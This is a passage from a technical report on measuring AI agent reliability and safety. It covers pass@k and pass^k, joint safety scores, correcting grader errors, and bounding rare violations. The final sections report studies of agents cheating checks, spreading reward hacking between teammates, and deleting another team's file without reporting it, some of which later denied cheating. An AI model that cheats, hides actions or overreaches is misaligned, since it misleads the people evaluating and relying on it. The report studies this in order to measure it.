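Walder and Karkhanis derive the expression for pass@k, and swapping passes with failures gives the one for pass^k. The k² appears because a small error in q_i changes q_i^k by about kq_i^{k−1} times that error.

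With q_i = 0.6, ten runs and k = 5, the exact standard error is 0.13 for pass^5 and 0.04 for pass@5. The standard error of pass^5 is larger than pass^5 itself, so an estimate of it for a single task is close to useless. The approximations give 0.10 and 0.02, which are too small, so they aren't reliable with only ten runs.

Averaging the estimates over tasks reduces the variance. If the tasks are a sample, an evaluator can use the per-task estimates in place of the pass rates in the earlier formula for sampled tasks. If the tasks are fixed, the variance of the average is the sum of the per-task variances divided by M².

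The bias of the plug-in estimate does not shrink in this way. On 100 tasks like the refund task, the unbiased estimate of pass^5 would have a standard error of about 0.013. The plug-in estimate would have a standard error of 0.015 and also be too high by 0.055 on average.

Li and colleagues nevertheless chose the plug-in estimate for Thinkingbox, their set of simulated business tasks, because the unbiased estimate is 0 whenever c is smaller than k and so can't distinguish between models on tasks they rarely pass. With k = n = 20, the unbiased estimate is 0 even for 19 passes out of 20, while the plug-in estimate is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. This is a real drawback, but choosing a smaller k seems a better remedy than using the plug-in estimate. Twenty runs can provide an unbiased estimate of pass^5, which is 0.75 for a task with 19 passes and 0.016 for one with 10.

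### Equal averages in Thinkingbox

Thinkingbox ran each task 20 times per model, and its results show how much the average can leave out. The table gives percentages of the 507 tasks for four of the 18 models. The unbiased estimate of pass^20 is the share of tasks the model passed in all 20 runs, and pass@20 is the share it passed at least once.

| Model | pass@1 | pass^20, published | All 20 runs passed | pass@20 |
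|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 79.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 30.6 | 25.2 | 91.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 46.9 | 45.6 | 71.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 13.4 | 93.9 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are almost equal on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra scores much higher on pass^20 and much lower on pass@20. Sampling error can't explain the gap in pass^20, where the 95% intervals are 42.6% to 51.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 14.4% to 20.8% for Kimi-K3.

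The difference comes from how the successes are spread across tasks. Of the 378 tasks on which GPT-6 Astra had the same result every time, it always passed 231 and never passed 147. Of Kimi-K3's 99 such tasks, it always passed 68 and never passed 31, and it passed the other 408 tasks in about 55% of runs. The earlier variance B is therefore about 0.21 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.12 for Kimi-K3. Because q is nearly the same for both, the larger B gives GPT-6 Astra a higher pass^2, roughly 0.55 compared with 0.44, and the gap widens at higher k.

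Which agent is better depends on how people will use it. For a random customer who gets one attempt, they are about equally good. GPT-6 Astra's failures are more predictable, so a company could find out which requests it can't handle and send those to a person. Kimi-K3 can complete almost every task in some attempts, which is useful if something reliably checks each attempt before it takes effect.

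GPT-5.4's published pass^20 of 30.6% is a plug-in estimate, but the model passed only 128 of the 507 tasks, or 25.2%, in all 20 runs. The 5.4-point gap comes from tasks it passed in most but not all runs. GPT-6 Astra had few such tasks, so its gap is only 1.3 points.

Claude Opus 5's entry of 47.53% is 241/507, the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs, although the table describes the column as plug-in. Its plug-in figure must be at least that high, so it stays ahead of GPT-6 Astra by either method. The size of its lead over GPT-5.4 does depend on the method: it is 16.9 points in the published figures, but 22.3 points if both models are scored by the share of tasks passed in all 20 runs.

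### At least one safe success, and a violation somewhere

Pass@k was designed for settings in which failed attempts do little harm. A programmer can generate ten versions of a function, test them all and keep one. An agent that acts on the world can't always discard its failures. If it emails a customer's details to a stranger on the first attempt, succeeding on the second doesn't undo the disclosure.

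Suppose an agent has q = 0.6 and g = 0.7 on a task, like the rates observed for the refund agent. Its joint pass@5 is 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99, but the chance that it breaks a rule at least once in those five runs is 1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83. Pass@k can be high despite such violations, even when a pass requires both safety and success, because only one of the k runs has to pass.

A more useful quantity is the probability that at least one of the k runs succeeds and none of them breaks a rule. All k runs are safe with probability g^k. Among these outcomes, the unwanted ones are those in which every run was a safe failure. A single run is a safe failure with probability g − q, so all k are with probability (g − q)^k. Subtracting gives

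$$P(\text{at least one success and no violation in } k \text{ runs})=g^k-(g-q)^k.$$

With the numbers above, this is 0.7⁵ − 0.1⁵ = 0.168, compared with a pass@5 of 0.99. The success rate s doesn't appear in the formula because when no run breaks a rule, every success is safe. With several tasks, we apply the formula to each task's q_i and g_i, then average the results.

The same method of counting groups gives an unbiased estimate. If a of the n runs were safe and c were both safe and successful, it is

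$$\frac{\binom{a}{k}-\binom{a-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The refund agent has a = 7 and c = 6, so for k = 5 the estimate is 21/252 = 0.083. Like the pass^5 estimate, it is very noisy because it comes from ten runs on one task.

Unlike pass@k, this probability doesn't always rise with k. A second run raises it only if safe failures (g − q) are more common than unsafe runs (1 − g). The refund agent had one safe failure and three unsafe runs, so a second run lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.48. For an agent with the same q but g = 0.99, the probability would rise from 0.60 with one run to 0.94 with five, then slowly fall with more runs.

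The formula assumes that all k runs take place. A shop would more likely stop after the first success. The chance of reaching a safe success with no violation on the way is then

$$q\,\frac{1-(g-q)^k}{1-(g-q)},$$

which is 0.67 for the refund agent's rates and k = 5. Stopping early avoids many violations, but 0.67 is still far from 0.99. The calculation also assumes that the shop can tell when a run has succeeded and that each retry starts from a clean state, which may not be true after a refund has gone to the wrong account.

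Training for pass@k can also be risky. Walder and Karkhanis develop a method for training models to maximise pass@k, and illustrate it with a simple problem in which the reward rises as a number x approaches 1 but drops to 0 once x exceeds 1. The model chooses a target for x, and each try misses it by a random amount. As k increases, the best target moves closer to 1, because only the best of the k tries counts and the tries that exceed 1 aren't penalised. If exceeding 1 were a safety violation, training for pass@k would encourage more violations.

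The effect also appears with real models, though not on every task. On mathematics problems, training Gemma 2 9B for pass@8 instead of pass@1 raised its pass@16 from 42.6% to 48.4% and lowered its pass@1 from 22.2% to 20.7%. On a set of visual puzzles, where ordinary training had made almost no progress, training for pass@8 raised both. None of these tasks had a safety verdict, so the experiments don't show how often such training would lead an agent to break rules.

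### Joint and safety-only versions

*Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (Wang, Das and colleagues, 2026) reports *sec-pass@k*, a joint version of pass@k for code generation. It uses the unbiased pass@k formula, but c counts only the programs that pass all the functional tests and in which CodeQL, a code analyser, finds no relevant vulnerability. Wang, Das and colleagues generated 100 programs for each of 17 programming scenarios and reported sec-pass@1, which is the average of S × G, like Completion under Policy.

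The joint count shows an improvement that functional tests alone would have missed. After the adjustment, the model DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B wrote working code 80.9% of the time, down from 82.9%, but its sec-pass@1 rose from 57.6% to 73.4%.

Wang and colleagues also report a conditional score, the chance that at least one of k working programs is secure. At k = 1 this is easy to interpret, and the published values equal sec-pass@1 divided by pass@1. At larger k, the score can be high even when most working programs are insecure. If only one working program in five is secure, a group of ten will include a secure one 89% of the time. That helps a developer who can recognise the secure program, but not one who picks any program that works.

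Both scores are easier to justify for code than for agents that act. A reviewer can reject a vulnerable program before it runs and does harm, but an agent's violation has already happened by the time a reviewer sees it.

*BARC-Bench* applies pass@k and pass^k to safety alone. Li, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *BARC-Bench*, wrote 110 ordinary office requests that leave room for a harmful mistake. In one of them, a manager wants a meeting with an employee about putting her on a formal improvement plan. The agent should book it without revealing the purpose on a calendar that the whole company can see. They ran four models five times on each task:

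| Model | Safe in all five runs | Safe in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.1% | 51.8% |

The other two models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were safe in all five runs on 72.7% and 37.3% of tasks.

Gemini is ahead on pass^5 and DeepSeek on pass@5, for the same reason as with GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3. Gemini had mixed results on 25 tasks and DeepSeek on 47, so DeepSeek was safe at least once on more tasks but safe every time on fewer. If we treat the tasks as a sample, Gemini's lead on pass^5 is nearly three standard errors, while DeepSeek's lead on pass@5 is less than one. The results therefore support the claim that Gemini is more consistently safe, but not the claim that DeepSeek is better on pass@5.

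These figures measure G, not S × G. The abstract describes the pass^5 figures as the share of tasks "completed safely" in every attempt, but an attempt also counts as safe if the agent stops and asks the user for a decision. An agent that asked every time would score 100%. Li, Luu and colleagues chose this scoring because they want to measure how often agents cause harm, and they acknowledge that it doesn't measure usefulness. The joint pass^5 can't be higher than the safety-only one, so GPT-6 Astra's would be at most 72.7%.

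Yuan and colleagues' aircraft-emergency benchmark uses a joint pass^k, which counts a task towards pass^3 only if all three runs reached every goal without violating a safety constraint. Gemini-3.5-flash and qwen3.7-max have nearly equal safe success rates, 0.594 and 0.589, but their pass^3 scores are 0.425 and 0.507. The pass^3 scores differ by 6 tasks out of 73, or about one standard error if the tasks are a sample, so qwen3.7-max may not really be more consistent.

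The two models rank in the opposite order on safety. Gemini-3.5-flash broke a constraint in 1 of its 219 runs, so it was safe in all three runs on 72 of the 73 tasks. Qwen3.7-max broke a constraint in 21 of its runs. With three runs per task, those 21 cover at least 7 tasks, so it was safe in all three runs on at most 66. A reader who saw only the joint pass^3 would prefer qwen3.7-max and wouldn't know that it broke constraints far more often.

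With only three runs per task, pass^3 is either 0 or 1 on each task. A task that the agent passes twice counts the same as one it never passes. Across the 12 models, this affects the 268 of 876 combinations of model and task (31%) that had mixed results.

### Counting unit tests as attempts

It is easy to use the wrong n in these formulas. A program usually has to pass many unit tests, each of which checks one small piece of its behaviour. *Beyond Pass@k* shows what happens when an evaluator uses the number of tests as n and the number of passed tests as c. Suppose two agents make one attempt each, and the first agent's program passes 4 of 10 tests while the second's passes 2 of 5. Both attempts fail, but the misapplied formula gives the first agent a pass@5 of 1 − 6/252 = 0.976. It gives the second a pass@5 of 1, because its program failed only three tests, so any group of five must include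 one that it passed.

One bug can make several tests fail together, so the tests are not independent attempts. More importantly, a program that passes only some of its tests hasn't done the task. The correct counts are n = 1 and c = 0, which give an estimate of 0 for pass@1 and no estimate for pass@5.

In a simulation with ten tasks, three agents and eight runs per task, the misapplied pass@5 averaged 0.966 and the correct one 0.042. The size of this gap depends on how the simulation generates its results, but a small trial with a real agent showed a gap in the same direction. Claude Code made one attempt at each of five SWE-bench Verified problems and passed an average of 80% of the hidden tests per problem, but it fully solved only one. *Beyond Pass@k* describes the misuse as current practice, but its examples come from its own evaluation framework, so it is unclear how common the error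 is elsewhere.

The proposed correction, reliability@k, sets n to the number of runs and c to the number that passed every test. This fixes the error, but the name is misleading because the formula is still the one for pass@k. Reliability@5 is therefore the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds. The paper's stated aim is to measure whether a single deliberate attempt will work, which is pass@1. An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent works every time needs pass^k.

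The paper also proposes a joint version that counts a run only if its code passes every test and scores at least 0.8 on a security scan. The scan looks for seven dangerous patterns and deducts one-seventh for each one found, so a program with one dangerous pattern scores 0.857 and still counts as secure. In a test of three agents, the joint scores were identical to the scores without the security condition, and this lenient threshold is one likely reason. Under the definition of G in this report, a single forbidden pattern would make the run unsafe.

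## Errors in judging success and safety

The standard errors above measure only sampling error and assume that the verdicts S and G are correct. If the grader makes systematic mistakes, adding runs brings the average closer to the wrong number.

### How graders reach a verdict

Evaluators decide S and G by checking the final state, applying fixed rules to the logged actions, or having a language model or a person read the run.

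A state check compares the database after the run with the one a correct run would leave. Li and colleagues tested how many failures weaker graders would miss in Thinkingbox. Of 121,680 runs by 12 models, 79,853 failed the benchmark's checks, nearly always because the database was wrong. In 80.9% of these failures, the agent had made at least one tool call that changes data and then ended the conversation normally. A grader that accepted all such runs, along with every successful run, would report a success rate of 87% when the true rate was 34%. A grader that rejected runs whose last tool response contained an error would still accept 67% of the failures.

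State checks have limits too. On 477 of the 507 tasks, Li and colleagues check only the database and other side effects. An agent that pays a refund correctly but tells the customer the refund was denied would still get S = 1. A safety violation, such as disclosing a secret in a message, may not show up in the database either. Each task also accepts only one final state, so Li and colleagues had to leave out tasks with several defensible solutions.

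Fixed rules give exact results when applied to logged actions, but they detect only the violations they were written to check for. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two older open models in a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting larger ones. When asked to move $2,000, one agent made two transfers of $1,000. A rule that checks each amount separately would pass both transfers.

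The result also depends on whether attempted violations count. On tasks that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the bank blocked them, and completed them in 41% when the bank let them through. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violations the agent carried out. It uses fixed rules when the log is enough to identify a violation, and a model judge when the request or the content has to be interpreted.

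Model judges can handle such cases, but people often disagree about them. *ScopeBench* (2026) tests whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. Five people labelled 100 runs to check its judge. They were unanimous on only 68, and the judge agreed with them on 67 of those. The judge flagged nine of the 26 runs that a majority had cleared, but at least one person had also seen a violation in eight of those nine. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), two people gave the same safety label to 80% of 160 runs, and the model judge agreed with individual people 78% of the time. A clearer rule would probably help more with borderline runs than a better judge. Below, the "true" verdict means the one that careful human reviewers would settle on.

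### The observed rate and its correction

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of safe successes that it passes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other runs that it passes by mistake. If the true safe success rate is q, the grader will on average report

$$p = q\cdot\text{TPR} + (1-q)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

Suppose q = 0.90, TPR = 0.95 and FPR = 0.20. The observed rate is then 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.875. With one run on each of 100 tasks, a typical 95% interval would be 81% to 94%, which includes the true 90%. With 10,000 tasks, the interval would narrow to about 86.9% to 88.1% and exclude the true rate, because more data reduce sampling error but not the bias from judging errors.

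The same grader can also overestimate q. An agent with q = 0.50 would score 0.575, because it has more bad runs for the grader to pass by mistake. The two kinds of error cancel at q = 0.80. The grader also makes agents look more alike, because it multiplies the difference between any two agents' rates by TPR − FPR, here 0.75.

*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle customer transactions, argues that evaluators should use a judge's measured error rate to correct the score, not just publish it alongside. Solving the equation for q gives the correction:

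$$q = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

In the example, this is (0.875 − 0.20)/0.75 = 0.90. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

In practice, evaluators have to estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, a sample of runs that people have also labelled. If it contains m₁ safe successes and m₀ other runs, and the judge grades N further independent runs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

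$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N}+\dfrac{q^2\,\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}+\dfrac{(1-q)^2\,\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}{(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2}.$$

More judged runs reduce only the first term. If people label 200 random runs in the example, about 180 will be safe successes and 20 won't. The corrected rate then has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points even with unlimited judged runs, while the average of the 200 human labels has a standard error of 2.1 points. Although this judge is right about 93.5% of the time, using it this way makes the estimate slightly less precise than using the human labels alone.

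### An error in either verdict

Evaluators often grade S and G separately, for example with a state check for S and a model judge for G. A run is recorded as Y = 1 only if both grades are 1. If each grader correctly identifies 95% of true 1s and their errors are independent, only about 90% of safe successes will be counted. An error in one grade changes the recorded Y only when the other grade is 1.

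This can distort comparisons between agents. Suppose the refund agent's true rates are 60% safe successes, 20% unsafe successes and 20% failures. The second agent from earlier also has 60% safe successes, but it safely hands over all remaining customers. Suppose also that the state check is always right, and the safety judge passes 95% of safe runs and 20% of unsafe ones. The refund agent's observed rate is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.61, and the second agent's is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. The refund agent scores higher, despite having the same true safe success rate, because the judge passes some of its unsafe successes.

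With the same graders, the combined verdict Y has an FPR of 10% for the refund agent and 0 for the second agent, so no single correction can fit both.

### When error rates differ between agents

Suppose an evaluator measures TPR₀ and FPR₀ on one set of runs and uses them to correct the score of another agent, on which the judge's true rates are TPR_a and FPR_a. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the error that remains however many runs there are:

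$$\frac{q(\text{TPR}_a-\text{TPR}_0)+(1-q)(\text{FPR}_a-\text{FPR}_0)}{\text{TPR}_0-\text{FPR}_0}.$$

The formulas also work for violations. In that case q is the violation rate, TPR is the share of violations that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of safe runs that it flags by mistake. An audit in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) shows how much these rates can change. A person and a model judge each labelled 855 pairs of responses, one written with the agent's memory and one without:

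| | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to the person | 9.7% | 20.7% |
| Unsafe according to the judge | 13.3% | 33.6% |
| Unsafe responses flagged | 79 of 83 | 175 of 177 |
| Safe responses flagged | 35 of 772 | 112 of 678 |

The judge labeled 4.5% of safe responses as unsafe without memory and 16.5% with it. Memory raised the rate of unsafe responses by 11 points according to the person's labels, but by 20 points according to the judge's. With memory, the person's labels gave a rate of 20.7% and the judge's gave 33.6%. Correcting the judge's rate with the error rates measured without memory lowers it only to 32.0%.

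Sharing a correction between models can reverse a comparison. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's uncorrected verdicts showed Gemma 12.7 points behind, and applying a shared correction widened the gap to 33.0 points, with an interval that excluded zero. This judge's TPR − FPR was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this difference, so a weak judge magnifies any mismatch between the shared rates and each model's own.

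Lee and colleagues recommend the correction partly because it stays valid when the share of correct answers differs between the calibration runs and the test runs. This holds if the judge's chance of error depends only on whether a run is really correct. That seems unlikely for agents, because a judge may miss some kinds of failure more often than others or make more errors on long runs. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis of web agents in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes in the shortest third of runs, but only 18% to 48% in the longest third. They caution that length may not be the cause.

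In a test on partly simulated data from four agents, a shared correction never ranked all four correctly in 250 repetitions, and its bias reached 24.5 points. A random human audit kept the bias below 0.3 points. In the audit, a statistical model predicts the human label of every run from the judge's verdict and other features, and people label a random sample of runs. For each sampled run, the evaluator takes the difference between the human label and the prediction, divides it by the probability of sampling that run, and adds the result to the prediction. With a 10% sample, each difference counts ten times, to account for the runs that nobody checked. The average over all runs is unbiased even if the judge is poor, provided that the human labels are right and no run's prediction uses that run's own label.

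Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer improves accuracy only on the kinds of runs it usually judges correctly. If the judge is right 80% of the time on some kind of run, a majority of three independent answers is right about 90% of the time. But if it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 35% of the time.

### Rare violations

False alarms matter most when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of runs contain a violation, and a judge flags 90% of those but also 5% of safe runs. Out of 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 with violations and 495 of the 9,900 without. Only 90 of the 585 flagged runs, about 15%, contain a violation, and the share of runs flagged, 5.85%, is nearly six times the true violation rate.

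The correction recovers the true rate of 1% if the evaluator knows the error rates exactly. If the evaluator uses a false alarm rate of 5% but it is really 6%, the corrected rate is 2.2%. If it is really 4%, the corrected rate is slightly negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the correction in a study of scientific peer review, sets negative results to zero. This avoids reporting a negative rate, but it can make an agent look free of violations when it isn't. Measuring a 5% false alarm rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 human-labelled safe runs, and an error of one point would still shift the corrected rate by more than the true rate of 1%.

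Having people review every flagged run is usually better. In the example, this takes 585 reviews and removes all the false alarms, but it doesn't find the ten violations that the judge missed, which are among the 9,415 unflagged runs.

### Testing a failure rate with few human labels

A developer may only need to know whether a failure rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, design a test for this that uses a small human-labelled set and a much larger set labelled only by a judge. TPR is now the share of failures that the judge flags. The test has three steps:

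1. Estimate TPR and FPR from the human-labelled set.
2. Convert the limit L into the rate that the judge would report at that limit, FPR + (TPR − FPR) × L.
3. Subtract a margin for sampling error, and certify the model only if the judge's observed failure rate is below the result.

A margin of 1.645 standard errors gives a 5% risk of certifying a model that is exactly at the limit. The standard error comes from the numerator of the variance formula above, with L in place of q.

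The simulations use a failure-rate limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels. If the judge flags 90% of failures and 10% of good responses, and the human-labelled set contains 20 failures, the converted limit is 30% and the margin is 5 points. The judge must therefore flag fewer than 25% of responses, which corresponds to a corrected failure rate of 18.7%. An ordinary test on the 100 human labels alone would require an observed failure rate below 17.9%. The 10,000 judge labels relax the requirement by less than one point because about 98% of the variance comes from estimating the judge's error rates.

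Feng and colleagues also tested the method on small models that classify toxic comments and on the safety of answers by Alpaca-7B, an older chat model. The method kept the rate of false certification near 5%. With good judges, it certified acceptable models more often than human labels alone did, but with weaker judges it could do worse. Feng and colleagues claim in the abstract that the method controls false certification in finite samples, but their theorem includes an error term that disappears only as the data sets grow. They also warn that their approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures.

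*Prediction-powered inference* uses the same two data sets differently. It starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by how much the judge's average differs between the large set and the human-labelled one:

$$\hat q = \bar Y_{\text{human}} + \lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{large}}-\hat p_{\text{human}}).$$

The weight λ depends on how informative the judge is. With a useless judge, λ is close to 0 and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the earlier example with 200 labels and q = 0.90, the best weight gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for human labels alone and 2.3 for the correction.

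In experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered tests usually certified acceptable models more often than their own test did, especially with poor judges. They accept the lower certification rate because their method estimates TPR and FPR, which helps a developer choose a judge. But a developer can calculate those rates from the same labels, so it seems better to use prediction-powered inference for the estimate and publish TPR and FPR alongside it. The human-labeled runs should come from the agent under test. On the biology questions, even this method overstated Gemma's lead, estimating it at 13 to 15 points, although it got the direction right.

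Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, instead estimate the failure rate, TPR and FPR together. They use maximum likelihood, choosing the three values that make all the human and judge labels most probable. They also restrict TPR and FPR to 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the human-labelled set. This prevents a handful of labels from producing extreme error rates, but it adds some bias because a 75% interval will often miss the true value.

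On toxic comments and chatbot safety data, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered and similar methods, roughly the gain from 10% more human labels. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and making a separate estimate for each group lowered the error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when labels were scarce. The paper's theory covers only fixed values of TPR and FPR, not ranges estimated from the same labels, so the evidence for the full method comes from these experiments.

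### The choice of judge

Even without human labels, an evaluator can measure how much the result depends on the judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) used three judges and several wordings of the judging instructions to score 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. He divided the variance of the average score among its sources, an approach he calls *total evaluation error*. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and disagreements about particular responses for another 16.7%. Variation between repeats of the same judgment accounted for less than 0.5%.

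In his applications to safety and political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included these sources, so the corrected intervals were about two to three times as wide. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only three judges, but the judge-related share stayed between 68% and 83% whichever one he left out.

Confidence intervals based on a single judge can become less reliable with more data. In a simulation based on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of model answers, 95% intervals from a single judge and wording contained the target reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. More comparisons narrow the interval around that judge's own average, which differs from the average over all the judges.

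For the safety test, Messing projects that three judges with three wordings would cut the standard error by 49% compared with one judge and one wording, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and repeating each judgment eight times would cut the standard error by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Other parts of the pipeline also matter, as the different rates from the Singapore and Korea institutes showed, but judges are easy to vary because the evaluator can regrade stored runs without repeating them.

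Messing measures whether judges agree, not whether they are right. The target in his Chatbot Arena simulation is the average over his judges and wordings, not the human votes. If all three judges overlooked the same kind of leak, they would agree and the interval would be narrow, but the estimated safety rate would be too high.

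## Violations too rare for the average to show

Even with a perfect grader, the safe success rate q barely changes when rare violations become much more common. Suppose an update raises an agent's violation rate from 0.1% to 1% of runs and changes nothing else. Then q falls by 0.9 percentage points if all the added violations occur in runs that would otherwise have been safe successes, and doesn't change if they all occur in runs that would have failed anyway. The earlier test with 100 fixed tasks and five runs per task had a standard error of 1.3 points, so it could easily miss this tenfold rise in violations.

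The number of violations is much more informative. In 500 runs, the agent would commit an average of 0.5 violations before the update and 5 after it, so the chance of seeing none falls from 61% to 0.7%. Evaluators should therefore publish the number of violations alongside q. For a careful agent that number will often be zero, which doesn't rule out violations in future runs.

### What a clean record rules out

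Write v for the violation rate, 1 − g. If each of N independent runs has probability v of a violation, the chance that none contains one is (1 − v)^N. The 95% upper bound is the value of v at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-v)^N=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation works because ln(1 − v) is close to −v when v is small, and ln 0.05 is close to −3. So 300 clean runs bound the rate at 1%, and 3,000 bound it at 0.1%. Ten clean runs leave open a rate as high as 26%. (The earlier Clopper–Pearson interval allowed up to 31%, because it uses 2.5% in place of 5%.)

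If the true rate were above the bound, at least one violation would have appeared in the test at least 95% of the time. A perfectly safe agent would get the same bound, so the bound is not an estimate of the rate. One violation in 300 runs raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and bringing it back to 1% would take roughly 470 runs in total with no further violations.

The same formula gives the chance that a test finds at least one violation:

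| Violation rate | 100 runs | 500 runs | 3,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 26% |

A test of 500 runs will therefore probably miss a one-in-a-thousand violation. If a shop then used that agent to serve 20,000 customers, it should expect about 20 violations. The calculation also assumes that the grader recognises every violation. If the grader catches only 90% of them, 300 runs without a flag put an upper bound of 1.1% on the violation rate. False alarms are also a problem at such low rates.

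### Why repeats can't replace new tasks

An evaluator could make 3,000 runs by trying 3,000 tasks once each or 100 tasks 30 times each. If all the runs are clean, the bound is 0.1% either way, but in the second case it applies only to the average violation rate on those 100 tasks. (It holds even if some of them are riskier than others, because for a given average, unequal rates make a clean record less likely.)

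Suppose an agent always breaks a rule when the customer paid in a foreign currency, which happens in 1% of requests, and never otherwise, so its violation rate is 1%. A random sample of 100 requests has a 37% chance of including no foreign payment. If it includes none, every run will be clean, however many times the evaluator repeats the tasks. With 30 runs per task, 3/N would give an upper bound of 0.1%, a tenth of the true rate.

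If no run shows a violation, the evaluator can bound the violation rate v for the whole population of tasks, however the violations are spread among them. A randomly drawn task has probability at least v of a violation in its n runs, because its first run alone has probability v. The chance that M such tasks are all clean is therefore at most (1 − v)^M, which gives a 95% upper bound on v of 1 − 0.05^(1/M). For 100 tasks this is 3%, whether the evaluator runs each task once or 30 times. Running new tasks is therefore a better way to rule out rare violations than repeating the same ones.

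All of this assumes that the tested tasks resemble the ones the agent will meet after release. A change in conditions can greatly affect how often agents cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six models, that could cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

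If a test of one agent working alone found no violations, it would bound the violation rate for agents working alone, but not for agents in a team. Violations in a team also aren't independent, because cheating spreads between neighbours, so one network of 256 agents provides less evidence than 256 separate runs.

### How often current agents cheat

In published tests, most current agents cheat far more often than once in a thousand runs. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent asked to free up space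 in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, there would be 125 runs per model, and every average would be a multiple of 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol's average is 1.1%, so some scenarios must have several variants. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If this is a 95% interval, it is about as wide as one from 140 independent runs. An agent that never cheated in 140 runs would show only that its rate is below about 2%. A test this precise can distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one, but not a rate of 0.8% from 0.1%.

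In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour on cybersecurity tasks. All five models it tested cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8% (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report).

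*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 1,518 runs, one for each combination of 22 models, 23 cybersecurity tasks and three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the agents passed in 41.5% of runs on average, but passed without cheating in only 26.1%. The second figure is a safe success rate that counts only cheating as a violation.

Kouremetis cites an earlier audit by NIST that found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges. On 40 of those tasks, NIST identified three cases in which GPT-5 used a solution it had found online, one such case for o3, and none for the other models. The higher rate in 2026 may come from newer models or from a broader definition of cheating, since the later audit also counted agents that read answers from files in the test equipment. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% overall under the strictest of the three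 prompts, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, but four models cheated more.

### Testing the risky cases more often

*Importance sampling* makes violations more common in the test, then corrects for having done so. Let P(r) be the probability of a run r after release, Q(r) its probability in the test, and V(r) = 1 if the run contains a violation. Then

$$v=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim Q}\!\left[V(r)\,\frac{P(r)}{Q(r)}\right].$$

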